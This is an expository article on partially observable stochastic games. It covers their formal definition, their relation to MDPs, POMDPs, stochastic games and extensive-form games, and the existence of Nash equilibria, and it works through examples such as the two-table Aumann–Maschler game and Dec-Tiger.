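# Partially observable stochastic games: definition, information structure and the existence of Nash equilibria

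## Decision problems, games and equilibrium: the background

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a changing environment, each seeing only part of what happens. The environment has a hidden state that changes from one stage to the next, depending on chance and the players' actions. Along the way, each player receives rewards and private observations. Examples include poker, two firms that compete for the same customers without seeing each other's costs, and a team of robots with unreliable sensors and no radio. The main theoretical question is whether such games have a Nash equilibrium, meaning a strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. The answer depends on how many choices and stages there are, what each player knows, and what each player remembers.

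A POSG with a single player is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in decision theory. If there are several players and they all see everything, it is a stochastic game, a model Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

### One player

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and rewards $R(s,a)$. At each stage the player sees the state $s$, picks an action $a$ and receives $R(s,a)$; the next state is then $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

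Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022) use a crying baby as their example in the chapter *Beliefs* of *Algorithms for Decision Making*. The baby is sated or hungry, and the caregiver can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. Feeding always leaves the baby sated. If it is not fed, a hungry baby stays hungry, and a sated one becomes hungry with probability 0.1. A hungry baby lowers the stage reward by 10, feeding lowers it by 5, and singing lowers it by 0.5.

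Suppose the caregiver can see whether the baby is hungry and two stages remain. The way to solve the problem is backwards. At the last stage no action can affect any later reward, so ignoring the baby is best, and the caregiver ends with −10 if it is hungry and 0 if it is sated. One stage earlier, feeding a hungry baby brings −15 now and 0 afterwards, while ignoring it brings −10 twice, so the caregiver should feed it. With a sated baby, feeding costs 5 and ignoring costs only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. In general, if $V_t(s)$ is the largest expected total reward from state $s$ with $t$ stages left, then $V_0=0$ and

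$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big].$$

There are finitely many actions, so the maximum always exists, and the player never needs to randomise. If play has no last stage, one usually multiplies a reward $t$ stages ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma<1$, which keeps the total finite.

Now hide the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the player receives, after taking action $a$ and landing in state $s'$, an observation $o$ with probability $O(o\mid a,s')$. Under the caregiver's silence a hungry baby cries with probability 0.8 and a sated one with probability 0.1. What the player can still have is a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states given everything observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it:

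$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid a,s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

Suppose the caregiver initially believes the baby is equally likely to be hungry or sated, ignores it, and hears it cry. The probability that the baby is still sated and cries is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.045. The probability that it is hungry and cries is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.44. Dividing each by their sum, 0.485, gives the new belief, 0.093 for sated and 0.907 for hungry.

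That belief is enough to choose an action. With two stages left and a probability $h$ of hunger, feeding yields −5 − 10$h$ in expectation and ignoring yields −1 − 19$h$, so feeding is better when $h$ exceeds 4/9. Singing reveals the state exactly, but that doesn't help here, because the last action is the same in either state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) states that, in general, a correctly computed belief contains all the information that the past gives about the current state. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs.

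A player can need more than the latest observation to choose an action well. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot moves along a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but a robot blocked by either end of the row stays put. The robot begins with belief 1/3 on each of the three identical squares. After one move east without reaching the goal, its beliefs in squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's observation is the same both times, but its beliefs differ because it remembers having moved. A strategy under partial observation is therefore a rule that chooses an action based on the player's private history, which is everything that player has observed and done. Computer scientists usually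 say "policy" instead of "strategy".

### Best responses and equilibrium

In a game with several players, each player's best strategy depends on what the others do. Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is a *best response* to $\sigma_{-i}$ if no other strategy $\sigma_i'$ gives $u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})>u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

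Matching pennies shows why players must sometimes randomise. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2; otherwise player 2 wins 1 from player 1. For any pair of definite choices, the loser would do better by turning their own coin over, so the game has no equilibrium in *pure* strategies, meaning rules that involve no randomness.

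A *mixed* strategy is a lottery over pure strategies that the player draws once, at the start. If player 1 shows heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. At $p=q=\tfrac12$ neither player can gain by changing strategy. This is the only equilibrium, because whenever one player favours heads or tails, the other's best response is a pure strategy that exploits the bias. At the equilibrium each player would do equally well with heads, tails or any mixture, but only an even split leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

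John Nash defined the equilibrium and in 1950 proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has one in mixed strategies. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call his proof "famously nonconstructive", meaning that it shows an equilibrium exists without giving a way to reach it. A game can also have several equilibria with quite different payoffs, and the definition does not select among them.

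### Value and saddle point

Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game: there are two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. A single payoff function $u(x,y)$ then describes everything, with player 1 choosing $x$ to make it large and player 2 choosing $y$ to make it small. Two numbers matter:

$$\underline{v}=\sup_x\inf_y u(x,y),\qquad \overline{v}=\inf_y\sup_x u(x,y).$$

Here sup and inf are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, which act like maximum and minimum but make sense even if no choice reaches them. The number $\underline v$ is the most that player 1 can guarantee, or come as close to guaranteeing as they like, against every reply. Similarly, $\overline v$ is the lowest upper limit that player 2 can impose on the payoff, or come as close to imposing as they like. Since $\inf_{y'}u(x,y')\le u(x,y)\le\sup_{x'}u(x',y)$ for any $x$ and $y$, we have $\underline v\le\overline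 v$. If the two are equal, their common number is the *value* of the game.

In matching pennies with pure strategies, $\underline v=-1$ and $\overline v=+1$, because whoever has to commit first loses. With mixed strategies, both values are 0. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that the two values are equal in every finite zero-sum game when mixed strategies are allowed. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a recent review, treats this theorem as the foundation of the field.

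A *saddle point* is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ with $u(x,y^*)\le u(x^*,y^*)\le u(x^*,y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. The first inequality means that player 1 cannot gain by deviating, and the second means the same for player 2, so the saddle points of a zero-sum game are exactly its Nash equilibria. The inequalities also imply $\overline v\le u(x^*,y^*)\le\underline v$. Since $\underline v\le\overline v$, all three quantities are equal, so the game has a value and every equilibrium gives player 1 that value as payoff.

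The converse fails. People often run together "sup inf equals inf sup" and "some pair of strategies attains that number", and in finite games this does no harm: expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, the set of lotteries is closed and bounded, and so optimal lotteries exist. With infinitely many choices the claims come apart. Let each player name a positive whole number, $m$ for player 1 and $n$ for player 2, and let the payoff be

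$$u(m,n)=\frac1n-\frac1m.$$

If player 1 names $m$, player 2 can bring the payoff as close to $-1/m$ as he likes by naming a large enough $n$, so $\underline v=\sup_m(-1/m)=0$. Similarly, $\overline v=\inf_n(1/n)=0$. The game therefore has value 0, and player 1 can secure a payoff of at least $-1/100$ by naming 100. But no number secures 0, and neither does any lottery over numbers, since the average of $1/m$ is always positive. Each player can always do better by naming larger numbers, so the game has no equilibrium.

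Attainment can also fail for only one player. If the payoff is $1/n$, every choice is optimal for player 1 but none is optimal for player 2. Similarly, in robust decision problems, where one agent plans against the worst case of uncertain probabilities, the agent may have an optimal plan even though no particular probabilities attain the worst case.

### Shapley's stochastic game

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, combined zero-sum games with a changing state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. The model has finitely many states, each with its own payoff table. In state $k$ the players simultaneously choose actions $i$ and $j$, and player 1 receives $a^k_{ij}$ from player 2. Play then stops with probability $s^k_{ij}>0$ or moves to state $l$ with probability $p^{kl}_{ij}$. Both players always know the current state,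 and in the version in Jérôme Renault's *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) they also learn each other's actions before the next stage.

The chance of stopping does the work of a discount factor. If no single payoff exceeds $M$ in size and play stops with probability at least $s$ at every stage, the expected total cannot exceed $M+(1-s)M+(1-s)^2M+\dots=M/s$. Shapley's theorem is that the game starting in state $k$ has a value $v_k$, and that these values are the only solution of the equations

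$$v_k=\operatorname{val}\Big[a^k_{ij}+\sum_l p^{kl}_{ij}\,v_l\Big]_{ij},$$

where $\operatorname{val}$ is the value, in mixed strategies, of the one-shot game with that table. The structure is that of the MDP recursion, with "value of a small game" in place of "maximum over actions".

As a one-state example, suppose two players repeat a version of matching pennies in which a match pays player 1 one unit and ends play, while a mismatch pays nothing and play continues with probability ½. If $v$ is the value of the game, the payoff table has 1 for a match and $v/2$ for a mismatch. It is optimal for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability, so $v=\tfrac12(1+v/2)$, which gives $v=2/3$. The value can also be found by starting with $v=0$ and repeatedly substituting the latest estimate into the right-hand side, which gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on towards 2/3.

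Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* why this always works. Applying the equations to any two guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $1-s$, so repeated application makes every guess converge to the same point. An optimal strategy is then to play, on each visit to state $k$, an optimal lottery for the one-shot table there. Such a strategy is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Arlington Fink later proved that stationary equilibria also exist in games with several players whose payoffs need not sum to zero, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* starts from this result.

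All of this requires the players to know the state, so that they agree on which game begins at the next stage and what it is worth. A single number $v_l$ can then summarize all future play. If the players have seen different things, there may be no such number, and player 1 must consider what player 2 has seen and what player 2 believes player 1 has seen.

### From 1953 to the POSG

Harold Kuhn's "Extensive Games and the Problem of Information", published in the same year as Shapley's paper, describes a game as a tree of moves and groups a player's decision points into *information sets*, points that the player cannot tell apart. Kuhn also proved that players with perfect recall, who never forget what they saw or did, can replace a lottery over whole plans with a separate lottery at each information set.

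Kuhn's players are uncertain about earlier moves, but they know the game. In three papers published in 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi modelled players who do not know one another's payoffs. Chance first draws a *type* for each player from a distribution that all the players know. A player's type represents their private information, and each player sees only their own. Uncertainty about the game thus becomes uncertainty about a move by chance, so the ordinary definition of equilibrium applies.

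In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied what happens to private information over time, in work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In an example in their style, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables for a long repeated zero-sum game, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 earns 1 in table A when the choices are top and left, and in table B when they are bottom and right. Every other outcome gives 0. If player 1 plays top in A and bottom in B, the average payoff is ½ at the first stage and 0 afterwards, because the first action reveals the table and player 2 then always picks the column that gives 0. If player 1 instead ignores the information and tosses a coin at every stage to choose between top and bottom, the average is ¼ per stage throughout, and player 1 cannot guarantee more over a long game. In these games, though, the hidden state never changes.

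The name "partially observable stochastic game" (POSG) came into use in artificial intelligence through work on teams of robots and other agents. In 2004 Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published an exact algorithm for finite-horizon POSGs in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. That July, Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues used the same name for robots with a shared goal in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*. Some authors call the same model a "partially observable Markov game". In a symposium version of the algorithm paper, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) explain that the POMDP method does not carry over directly because each agent can hold a different belief. They therefore let each agent hold joint beliefs about the state and the other agents' future plans. They also observe that a POSG with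 a fixed number of stages is one of Kuhn's extensive games, so the theorems that Kuhn and Nash had proved half a century earlier can be applied to it.

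## The formal definition of a partially observable stochastic game

A partially observable stochastic game is a list, or tuple, of nine components:

$$\big\langle N,\;S,\;b_0,\;(A_i)_{i\in N},\;(\Omega_i)_{i\in N},\;P,\;O,\;(R_i)_{i\in N},\;H\big\rangle .$$

- $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of players.
- $S$ is a finite set of states.
- $b_0$ is the initial distribution: $b_0(s,o)$ is the probability that play begins in state $s$ with first observations $o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$, one for each player.
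- $A_i$ is the finite set of player $i$'s actions. A joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ contains one action per player.
- $\Omega_i$ is the finite set of observations that player $i$ can receive.
- $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $O(o\mid a,s')$ is the probability that the players receive the joint observation $o$ after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$.
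- $R_i(s,a)$ is player $i$'s reward for a stage with state $s$ and joint action $a$.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of stages. If play has no last stage, a discount factor $\gamma<1$ takes its place.

All the players know this list. During play they may not know the state or one another's observations.

The observation function assigns a probability to the whole list $o$ because the players' observations can be correlated. For example, when a dealer turns a card face up, everyone sees the same card. Bernstein and colleagues merge $P$ and $O$ into one function $P(s',o\mid s,a)$, which in the notation used here equals the product $P(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o\mid a,s')$. The merged function also lets an observation depend on the old state $s$, but separate functions can do the same if the current state includes the previous one.

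Authors also differ on how play begins. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, draw only a state at the start, so the players choose their first actions before observing anything. To model a game that begins with a deal of cards, one adds an opening stage in which actions have no effect and the players receive their first observations at the end. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, do this with an initial state in which nobody acts.

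The definition gives a player the same actions in every state. If an action makes no sense in some state, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) makes it lead to a state that play never leaves and that is the worst possible for the player who chose the action. Kovařík and colleagues instead let the legal actions vary with the state, and assume that players can always work out their own legal actions from what they know. Without that assumption, a player could tell two states apart by seeing that their legal actions differ.

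### The two-table game

The running example is a two-stage version of the Aumann–Maschler game. A fair coin toss determines the payoff table for both stages, either table A, which pays 1 only at (Top, Left), or table B, which pays 1 only at (Bottom, Right). In each stage, player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount in that cell. The players do not observe the stage payoffs.

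As a tuple, the game has $N=\{1,2\}$, $S=\{A,B\}$, $A_1=\{\text{Top},\text{Bottom}\}$, $A_2=\{\text{Left},\text{Right}\}$ and $H=2$, with no discounting. The initial distribution gives each table probability ½. The table never changes, so $P(s\mid s,a)=1$ for every state and joint action. The rewards are

$$R_1(A,(\text{Top},\text{Left}))=R_1(B,(\text{Bottom},\text{Right}))=1,$$

with $R_1=0$ otherwise and $R_2=-R_1$.

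After the first stage each player sees the pair of actions, so $O$ gives probability 1 to the outcome in which both players' observations are $(a_1,a_2)$. Each player's first observation is chosen separately, and what it reveals about the table makes a large difference to the game. In the calculations below, the first observation is blank for both players, so neither learns the result of the coin toss.

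### One stage, in order

At stage $t$ the game is in some state $s_t$, and player $i$ has a private history

$$h_{i,t}=(o_{i,1},\,a_{i,1},\,o_{i,2},\,\dots,\,a_{i,t-1},\,o_{i,t}).$$

1. All the players choose their actions at the same time. Player $i$'s strategy $\sigma_i$ gives each action $a_i$ a probability $\sigma_i(a_i\mid h_{i,t})$, which may depend on $h_{i,t}$ and on nothing else.
2. Each player's reward $R_i(s_t,a_t)$ is added to their total, whether or not they see it.
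3. Chance draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$.
4. Chance draws the joint observation $o_{t+1}$ from $O(\cdot\mid a_t,s_{t+1})$, and player $i$ sees only $o_{i,t+1}$.
5. Each player adds their own action and observation to their private history.

Players therefore learn about one another's actions only through their observations. In the two-table game the observation contains both actions, but in general a player may not even know that somebody else acted. The model has no separate component for messages, but agents can send them through actions and observations. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of one agent with an action "mark blackboard" and another with an observation "mark on blackboard".

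### The probability of a path and the expected payoff

A path is a complete record of play, $\tau=(s_1,o_1,a_1,s_2,o_2,a_2,\dots,s_H,o_H,a_H)$. Under a strategy profile $\sigma=(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$ its probability is the product of the probabilities of everything that happens along it:

$$\Pr(\tau\mid\sigma)=b_0(s_1,o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,O(o_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_{t+1})\;\prod_{i\in N}\prod_{t=1}^{H}\sigma_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}).$$

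Player $i$'s expected payoff is the average of the total reward over all paths:

$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{\tau}\Pr(\tau\mid\sigma)\sum_{t=1}^{H}R_i(s_t,a_t).$$

In the two-table game, suppose player 1 plays Top with probability 2/3 at both stages. Player 2 starts with Left, then switches to Right if player 1 played Top and stays with Left otherwise. The path with table A, (Top, Left) and then (Top, Right) has probability ½ × 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/9 and pays player 1 one unit. The only other paths that pay anything are these three:

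- table A, (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right);
- table A, (Bottom, Left), (Top, Left);
- table B, (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right).

Each has probability 1/9 and pays 1, so player 1's expected payoff is 5/9.

The product formula splits into one factor that depends only on the rules of the game and one factor for each player. If player 2 changes strategy, only player 2's factor changes. Player 2 can change the probability of a hidden state only through their actions, which can depend only on their own history.

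Listing all paths quickly becomes impractical, so Oliehoek and Amato fix the strategies and work backwards, computing the expected future reward from each combination of a state and the players' histories. Once the strategies are fixed, these combinations form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position.

With an infinite horizon, the reward at stage $t$ has weight $\gamma^{t-1}$. If no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the rewards after stage $T$ change the total by at most $\gamma^T M/(1-\gamma)$, so a long enough finite game approximates the infinite one. Another criterion is the long-run average reward per stage. Because the running averages may not converge, Latha and colleagues take their lower limit, roughly the lowest level they keep returning to.

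### Simultaneous and alternating moves

Many papers let the players move in turn. One can rewrite a game with simultaneous moves in this form, provided that no player sees the others' moves from the same round before choosing their own. Delage and colleagues do this for matching pennies, using three states: a start state, "heads" and "tails". In the first stage only player 1's action matters, and the next state records it. In the second stage only player 2's action matters, and the payoff depends on whether it matches the recorded one. Both players receive only blank observations, so player 2 has to guess, and the value is still 0. If player 2 observed the state, player 2 would win every time and the value would be −1.

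Kovařík and colleagues give a general method that replaces each state with a chain of states in which the players choose one after another. Each state in the chain records the choices made so far, but no player observes anything informative along the chain. After the last choice, chance draws the next state, and the players receive their rewards and observations. The order in which the players choose does not affect the result.

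Converting a turn-based game into one with simultaneous moves is easier than the reverse. Every player chooses at every stage, but $P$, $O$ and $R_i$ do not depend on the choices of players whose turn it is not. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) use alternating moves for games in which an agent's opponent picks the transition probabilities. They note that simultaneous choice is equivalent to this opponent moving first, because the agent never sees the opponent's pick.

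With two players, the conversion also turns each stage into two, so the horizon doubles and the discount factor becomes $\sqrt\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. The long-run average reward per stage halves, but this doesn't change which strategies are best.

### Random and deterministic observations

In some definitions the observation is a fixed function of the state, with no chance involved. This looks like a restriction, but one can move the randomness into the state. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) gives the construction for one player. Each new state is a pair $(s,o)$ of an old state and an observation, the transition probabilities are

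$$P'\big((s',o')\mid(s,o),a\big)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o'\mid a,s'),$$

and the player in state $(s,o)$ simply observes $o$.

The crying baby problem has four state-observation pairs. If the baby is sated and the caregiver ignores it, the next pair is (sated, quiet) with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, (sated, crying) with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, (hungry, crying) with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and (hungry, quiet) with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The caregiver observes only the second entry of the pair and has to infer the first.

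With several players, the new state contains the whole joint observation, and player $i$ sees only the $i$-th entry. Every sequence of actions and observations keeps its probability, so every strategy profile keeps its payoffs. However, the state space $S$ grows by a factor of up to $|\Omega_1|\times\dots\times|\Omega_n|$. Deterministic observations make proofs shorter, but robotics papers usually keep random ones because they make sensor noise easier to describe.

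### Observed rewards

The definition doesn't require players to see their rewards. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet without looking inside. The thief's reward is already determined, but the thief doesn't know what it is.

A reward depends on the hidden state, so a player who sees it can learn something about that state. In the two-table game, if the players choose (Top, Left), player 1 can infer from a payoff of 1 that the table is A, or from a payoff of 0 that it is B. After (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left), the payoff is 0 at either table, so player 1 learns nothing from it.

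This changes the game's value. If neither player ever sees a payoff, each stage amounts to playing the average of the two tables, which has ½ at (Top, Left), ½ at (Bottom, Right) and 0 elsewhere. The value of each stage is then ¼, so the value of the game is ½. If both players see the first payoff, they learn the table after (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right), and player 2 can hold the second stage to 0 by choosing the column of zeros. After the other two combinations, the second stage still has value ¼. The total over both stages is therefore ½ + 0 when the players learn the table and 0 + ¼ when they do not. Each player's best choice in the first stage is to toss a fair coin, and the game's value falls to 3/8.

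Oliehoek and Amato require that if the players see rewards, the model must include them in the observations, so that the strategy's input, $h_{i,t}$, contains everything the player knows. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state too, as $R_i(s,a,s')$. Replacing this reward with its average over $s'$ doesn't change any expected payoff, provided that the observations still include the actual reward whenever the players see it.

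### Special cases

Several better-known models are POSGs with a restriction on one component.

| Restriction | Model |
|---|---|
| One player | POMDP |
| Identical rewards, $R_1=\dots=R_n$ | decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) |
| Every player's observation reveals the state | stochastic game |
| The state never changes, $P(s\mid s,a)=1$ | repeated game with incomplete information |
| One stage, with private first observations | Harsanyi's game with types |

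In a Dec-POMDP all players share the same payoff. Any profile that maximizes it is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can raise it alone. Players also don't need to randomize, because the expected payoff of a randomized profile is an average of the payoffs of pure profiles, so some pure profile does at least as well. When the players' rewards differ, there is no common payoff to maximize, and a pure equilibrium may not exist, as in matching pennies.

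A team can still find it hard to coordinate. Oliehoek and Amato describe a standard test problem, Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. If both listen, the team loses 2, and each agent independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The team gets 20 if both open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

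Suppose there are two stages, and each agent listens once and then opens the door away from the noise. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they disagree with probability 0.255. The expected payoff is

$$-2+0.7225\times20-0.0225\times50-0.255\times100=-14.175,$$

much worse than the −4 from listening twice. If the agents could compare what they heard, they could open a door when they agreed and listen again when they didn't. The last term would then be −0.255 × 2, and the expected payoff would be 10.815.

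Oliehoek and Amato point out that the traditional tuple is the same whether the agents keep their observations private or share them all. The definition of a POSG must therefore also state that each player's strategy depends only on that player's private history. If the agents share all their observations, the problem becomes a POMDP in which a single decision maker chooses the joint action.

In a stochastic game, each player's own observation must reveal the state. It is not enough for the players' combined observations to reveal it, as when each of several robots knows only its own position. Such a team still faces a decentralized problem, and Oliehoek and Amato report that in the worst case it is as hard to solve as a general Dec-POMDP.

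A game whose state never changes can still be dynamic, because an action may reveal private information, as in Aumann and Maschler's games. With the blank first observations, no player has private information about the table, so their actions reveal nothing about it.

### From the tuple to a game tree

Oliehoek and Vlassis (2006), in *Dec-POMDPs and extensive form games*, showed that every POSG can be written in Kuhn's extensive form. For a finite horizon, the root of the game tree is a chance move that draws the first state and observations. The players then choose actions one at a time, as in the conversion to alternating moves. Another chance move draws the next state and observations, and so on until stage $H$. Each leaf records each player's total reward along the path to it.

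Two nodes at which player $i$ moves belong to the same information set exactly when player $i$'s private history $h_{i,t}$ is the same at both. A strategy in the tree assigns a lottery over actions to each information set, so it is the same object as a strategy in the POSG.

In the two-table game the coin toss leads to two nodes for player 1, one for each table. They form a single information set, because player 1 doesn't know which table was chosen. Player 2 then has four nodes, one for each combination of table and row, again in a single information set. At the second stage player 1 has eight nodes in four information sets of two nodes each, one set for each pair of first-stage actions. Player 2 has sixteen nodes in four sets of four. The tree ends in 32 leaves.

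Every tree built this way has perfect recall, since a private history contains all the earlier ones. Kovařík and colleagues prove conversely that any extensive game with perfect recall comes from some POSG, as long as its nodes can be assigned times that increase along every path and are equal within each information set. No such assignment exists if, for example, a coin decides which of two players moves first, and neither player learns the order or the other's move. Each player's information set then contains one node before the other player's move and another after it. Kovařík and colleagues exclude such games because people can keep track of time and so cannot be made to play them. In a POSG, every player receives an observation after each stage, even if it is blank, and can count the stages.

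The compact form mostly avoids repetition. The two-table game with ten stages has a tree with 2 × 4¹⁰ = 2,097,152 leaves, but its tuple differs from that of the two-stage game only in $H$. A single Dec-Tiger agent has three actions and two observations, so after ten stages it has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible private histories. The tree also does not show directly that the future depends on the past only through the current state and what the players know. In the two-table game, the second stage has the same moves and payoffs after every first-stage outcome at table A, but the tree contains a separate copy for each outcome.

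The usual tree also omits what a player knows while waiting, because it groups a player's nodes only where that player moves. Kovařík and colleagues show that POSGs in which the players learn things at different times can produce the same tree. The omission doesn't affect the equilibria, because knowledge affects a player's payoff only when they can act on it, but it matters for algorithms that divide a game into smaller parts according to what everyone can see, as the strongest poker programs do.

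## Information structure: who knows what, and when

In the two-table game, player 1 can expect a total of 1/2 over the two stages if neither player learns which table the coin selected. If only player 1 learns it, the total rises to 3/4, or to 1 if player 2 also cannot see which rows player 1 picks. All three versions have the same states, transition probabilities and rewards. They differ in their *information structure*, which specifies what each player knows whenever they choose an action.

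To define it exactly, let $\tau_t=(s_1,o_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,o_t)$ be the complete record of play up to the choice at stage $t$. The information structure is the family of all the players' private histories,

$$\big(h_{i,t}\big)_{i\in N,\;1\le t\le H},$$

each understood as a function that picks out of $\tau_t$ what player $i$ has seen and done.

Three components of the nine-part tuple determine the information structure: the initial distribution $b_0$, the observation sets $\Omega_i$ and the observation function $O$. Changing player 1's first observation from a blank to the table's letter, so that $b_0(A,(A,\text{blank}))=b_0(B,(B,\text{blank}))=\tfrac12$, reveals the table to player 1. Having $O$ send player 2 only $a_2$ instead of $(a_1,a_2)$ hides the rows from player 2. Neither change affects $S$, $P$ or $R_i$.

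Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, use "information structure" more broadly, to describe which past events directly affect each later one. This covers both what the players know and what drives the hidden state. They argue that this structure should be stated explicitly in a model, because the standard models assume a very regular one. In a POMDP, for instance, there is a state, and each observation is a noisy measurement of it. They call their own, more general model a partially observable *sequential* game, also abbreviated POSG.

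### The two-table game under five structures

| Who knows the table | What player 2 sees after stage 1 | Player 1's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | both actions | 1/2 |
| Only player 1 | both actions | 3/4 |
| Only player 1 | only the column | 1 |
| Only player 2 | both actions | 0 |
| Both players | both actions | 0 |

If neither player knows the table, the total value is ½, or ¼ per stage, as calculated earlier. If player 2 knows the table, the value is 0, whether or not player 1 also knows it. Player 2 can always pick the column of zeros, which is Right in table A and Left in table B, and cannot do better because no payoff is negative.

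Now suppose that only player 1 knows the table and player 2 never sees which row player 1 chooses. Player 1 can play Top in A and Bottom in B at both stages. If player 2 picks Left with probability $q$, the expected stage payoff is ½$q$ + ½(1 − $q$) = ½, so player 1 gets 1 in total. Player 2 can keep the total from going higher by choosing each column with probability ½ at each stage, because then every row has an expected payoff of at most ½ in either table.

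If player 2 does see the rows, using the knowledge gives it away. Call Top the paying row in table A and Bottom the paying row in table B. Suppose that in the first stage player 1 picks the paying row with probability $x$, where $x$ is at least ½. The first-stage payoff is then $x/2$ on average, whichever column player 2 picks. After seeing the row, player 2 believes with probability $x$ that it was the paying one, and picks the column that gives 0 if so. In the second stage player 1 has nothing left to protect and always picks the paying row, but this earns 1 only when player 2 has guessed wrong, which has probability $1-x$. The total is

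$$\frac{x}{2}+(1-x)=1-\frac{x}{2}.$$

Playing the paying row for certain in the first stage brings player 1 a total of only ½, the same as without the knowledge. Tossing a coin, $x=\tfrac12$, brings ¾. For $x<\tfrac12$ the total is $3x/2$, which is less than ¾. So player 1 hides the knowledge in the first stage, giving up ¼, and uses it in the second to gain ½. Player 1 cannot guarantee more, because player 2 has a strategy that holds the total to ¾.

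With more stages, player 1 waits longer before using the information. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, calculate the value of this game for one to five stages. In the units used here, the average per stage falls from 0.5 for one stage to 0.375, 0.333, 0.321 and 0.307, and it approaches 0.25, the value without any knowledge of the table, as the number of stages grows. For two or three stages, the best plan is to hide the information until the last stage. With four or more, revealing a very small amount of information earlier gives a tiny gain.

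They also had 33 pairs of people play the game in a laboratory in Strasbourg. Over two stages, the players who knew the table averaged a total of 0.63, less than the theoretical 0.75 but more than the 0.50 earned by uninformed players in a separate group. The difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10% level in this two-stage game. Player 2's columns matched the table more often than the theory predicts, so the informed players had not fully hidden what they knew.

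### Common types of information structure

Information is *symmetric* if all the players know the same things at every stage. They then share one belief about the hidden state, so no one has to guess what the others believe. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) shows how to turn such a game into a stochastic game whose state is the shared belief, which everyone observes. In the two-table game with probability $p$ on table A, the average table has $p$ at (Top, Left), $1-p$ at (Bottom, Right) and zeros elsewhere, and its value is $p(1-p)$. If neither player knows the table, but between the stages both hear a report that names the correct one with probability 0.8, the shared belief moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The second stage is then worth 0.16 instead of 0.25, so the total over both stages is 0.41, compared with 0.5 without the report.

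With *one-sided* information, one player knows the state and everything the other player sees. For example, a burglar is in this position if the guard hears only occasional noises and the burglar can both watch the guard and hear the same noises. Player 1 is also in this position in the second and third rows of the table above. The better-informed player can work out the other's private history exactly and, given the strategies, the other's belief. The other player can only form a belief about the state and the better-informed player's history.

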